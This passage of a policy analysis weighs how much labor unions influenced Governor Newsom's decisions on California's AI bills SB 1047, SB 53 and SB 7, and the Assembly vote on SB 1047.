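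Unions put few resources into either frontier bill, and their support had no visible result. No known amendment came from them, and Newsom did not credit them when he signed SB 53.

Labor also made its strongest appeal to Newsom over SB 1047, when SAG-AFTRA wrote to him and its leaders signed the artists' letter, but he vetoed the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, although no union is known to have appealed to him for it. SB 1047 was the harder bill and needed more help, which means the difficulty of the bill mattered more than the unions' help.

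Newsom vetoed SB 7 even though labor had sponsored it, a much larger commitment than an endorsement. He signed its successor only after the bill's author had removed what Newsom disliked most and union leaders had brought up his presidential campaign. If labor needed both for a bill at the top of its own agenda, a routine endorsement of someone else's bill is unlikely to have swayed him.

This is the stronger argument about Newsom, but it is weaker for the Assembly vote on SB 1047, when members had SEIU's endorsement in front of them and the bill had only seven votes to spare. Interviews with the 48 members who voted for it would probably reveal more about the unions' influence than more lobbying figures would.
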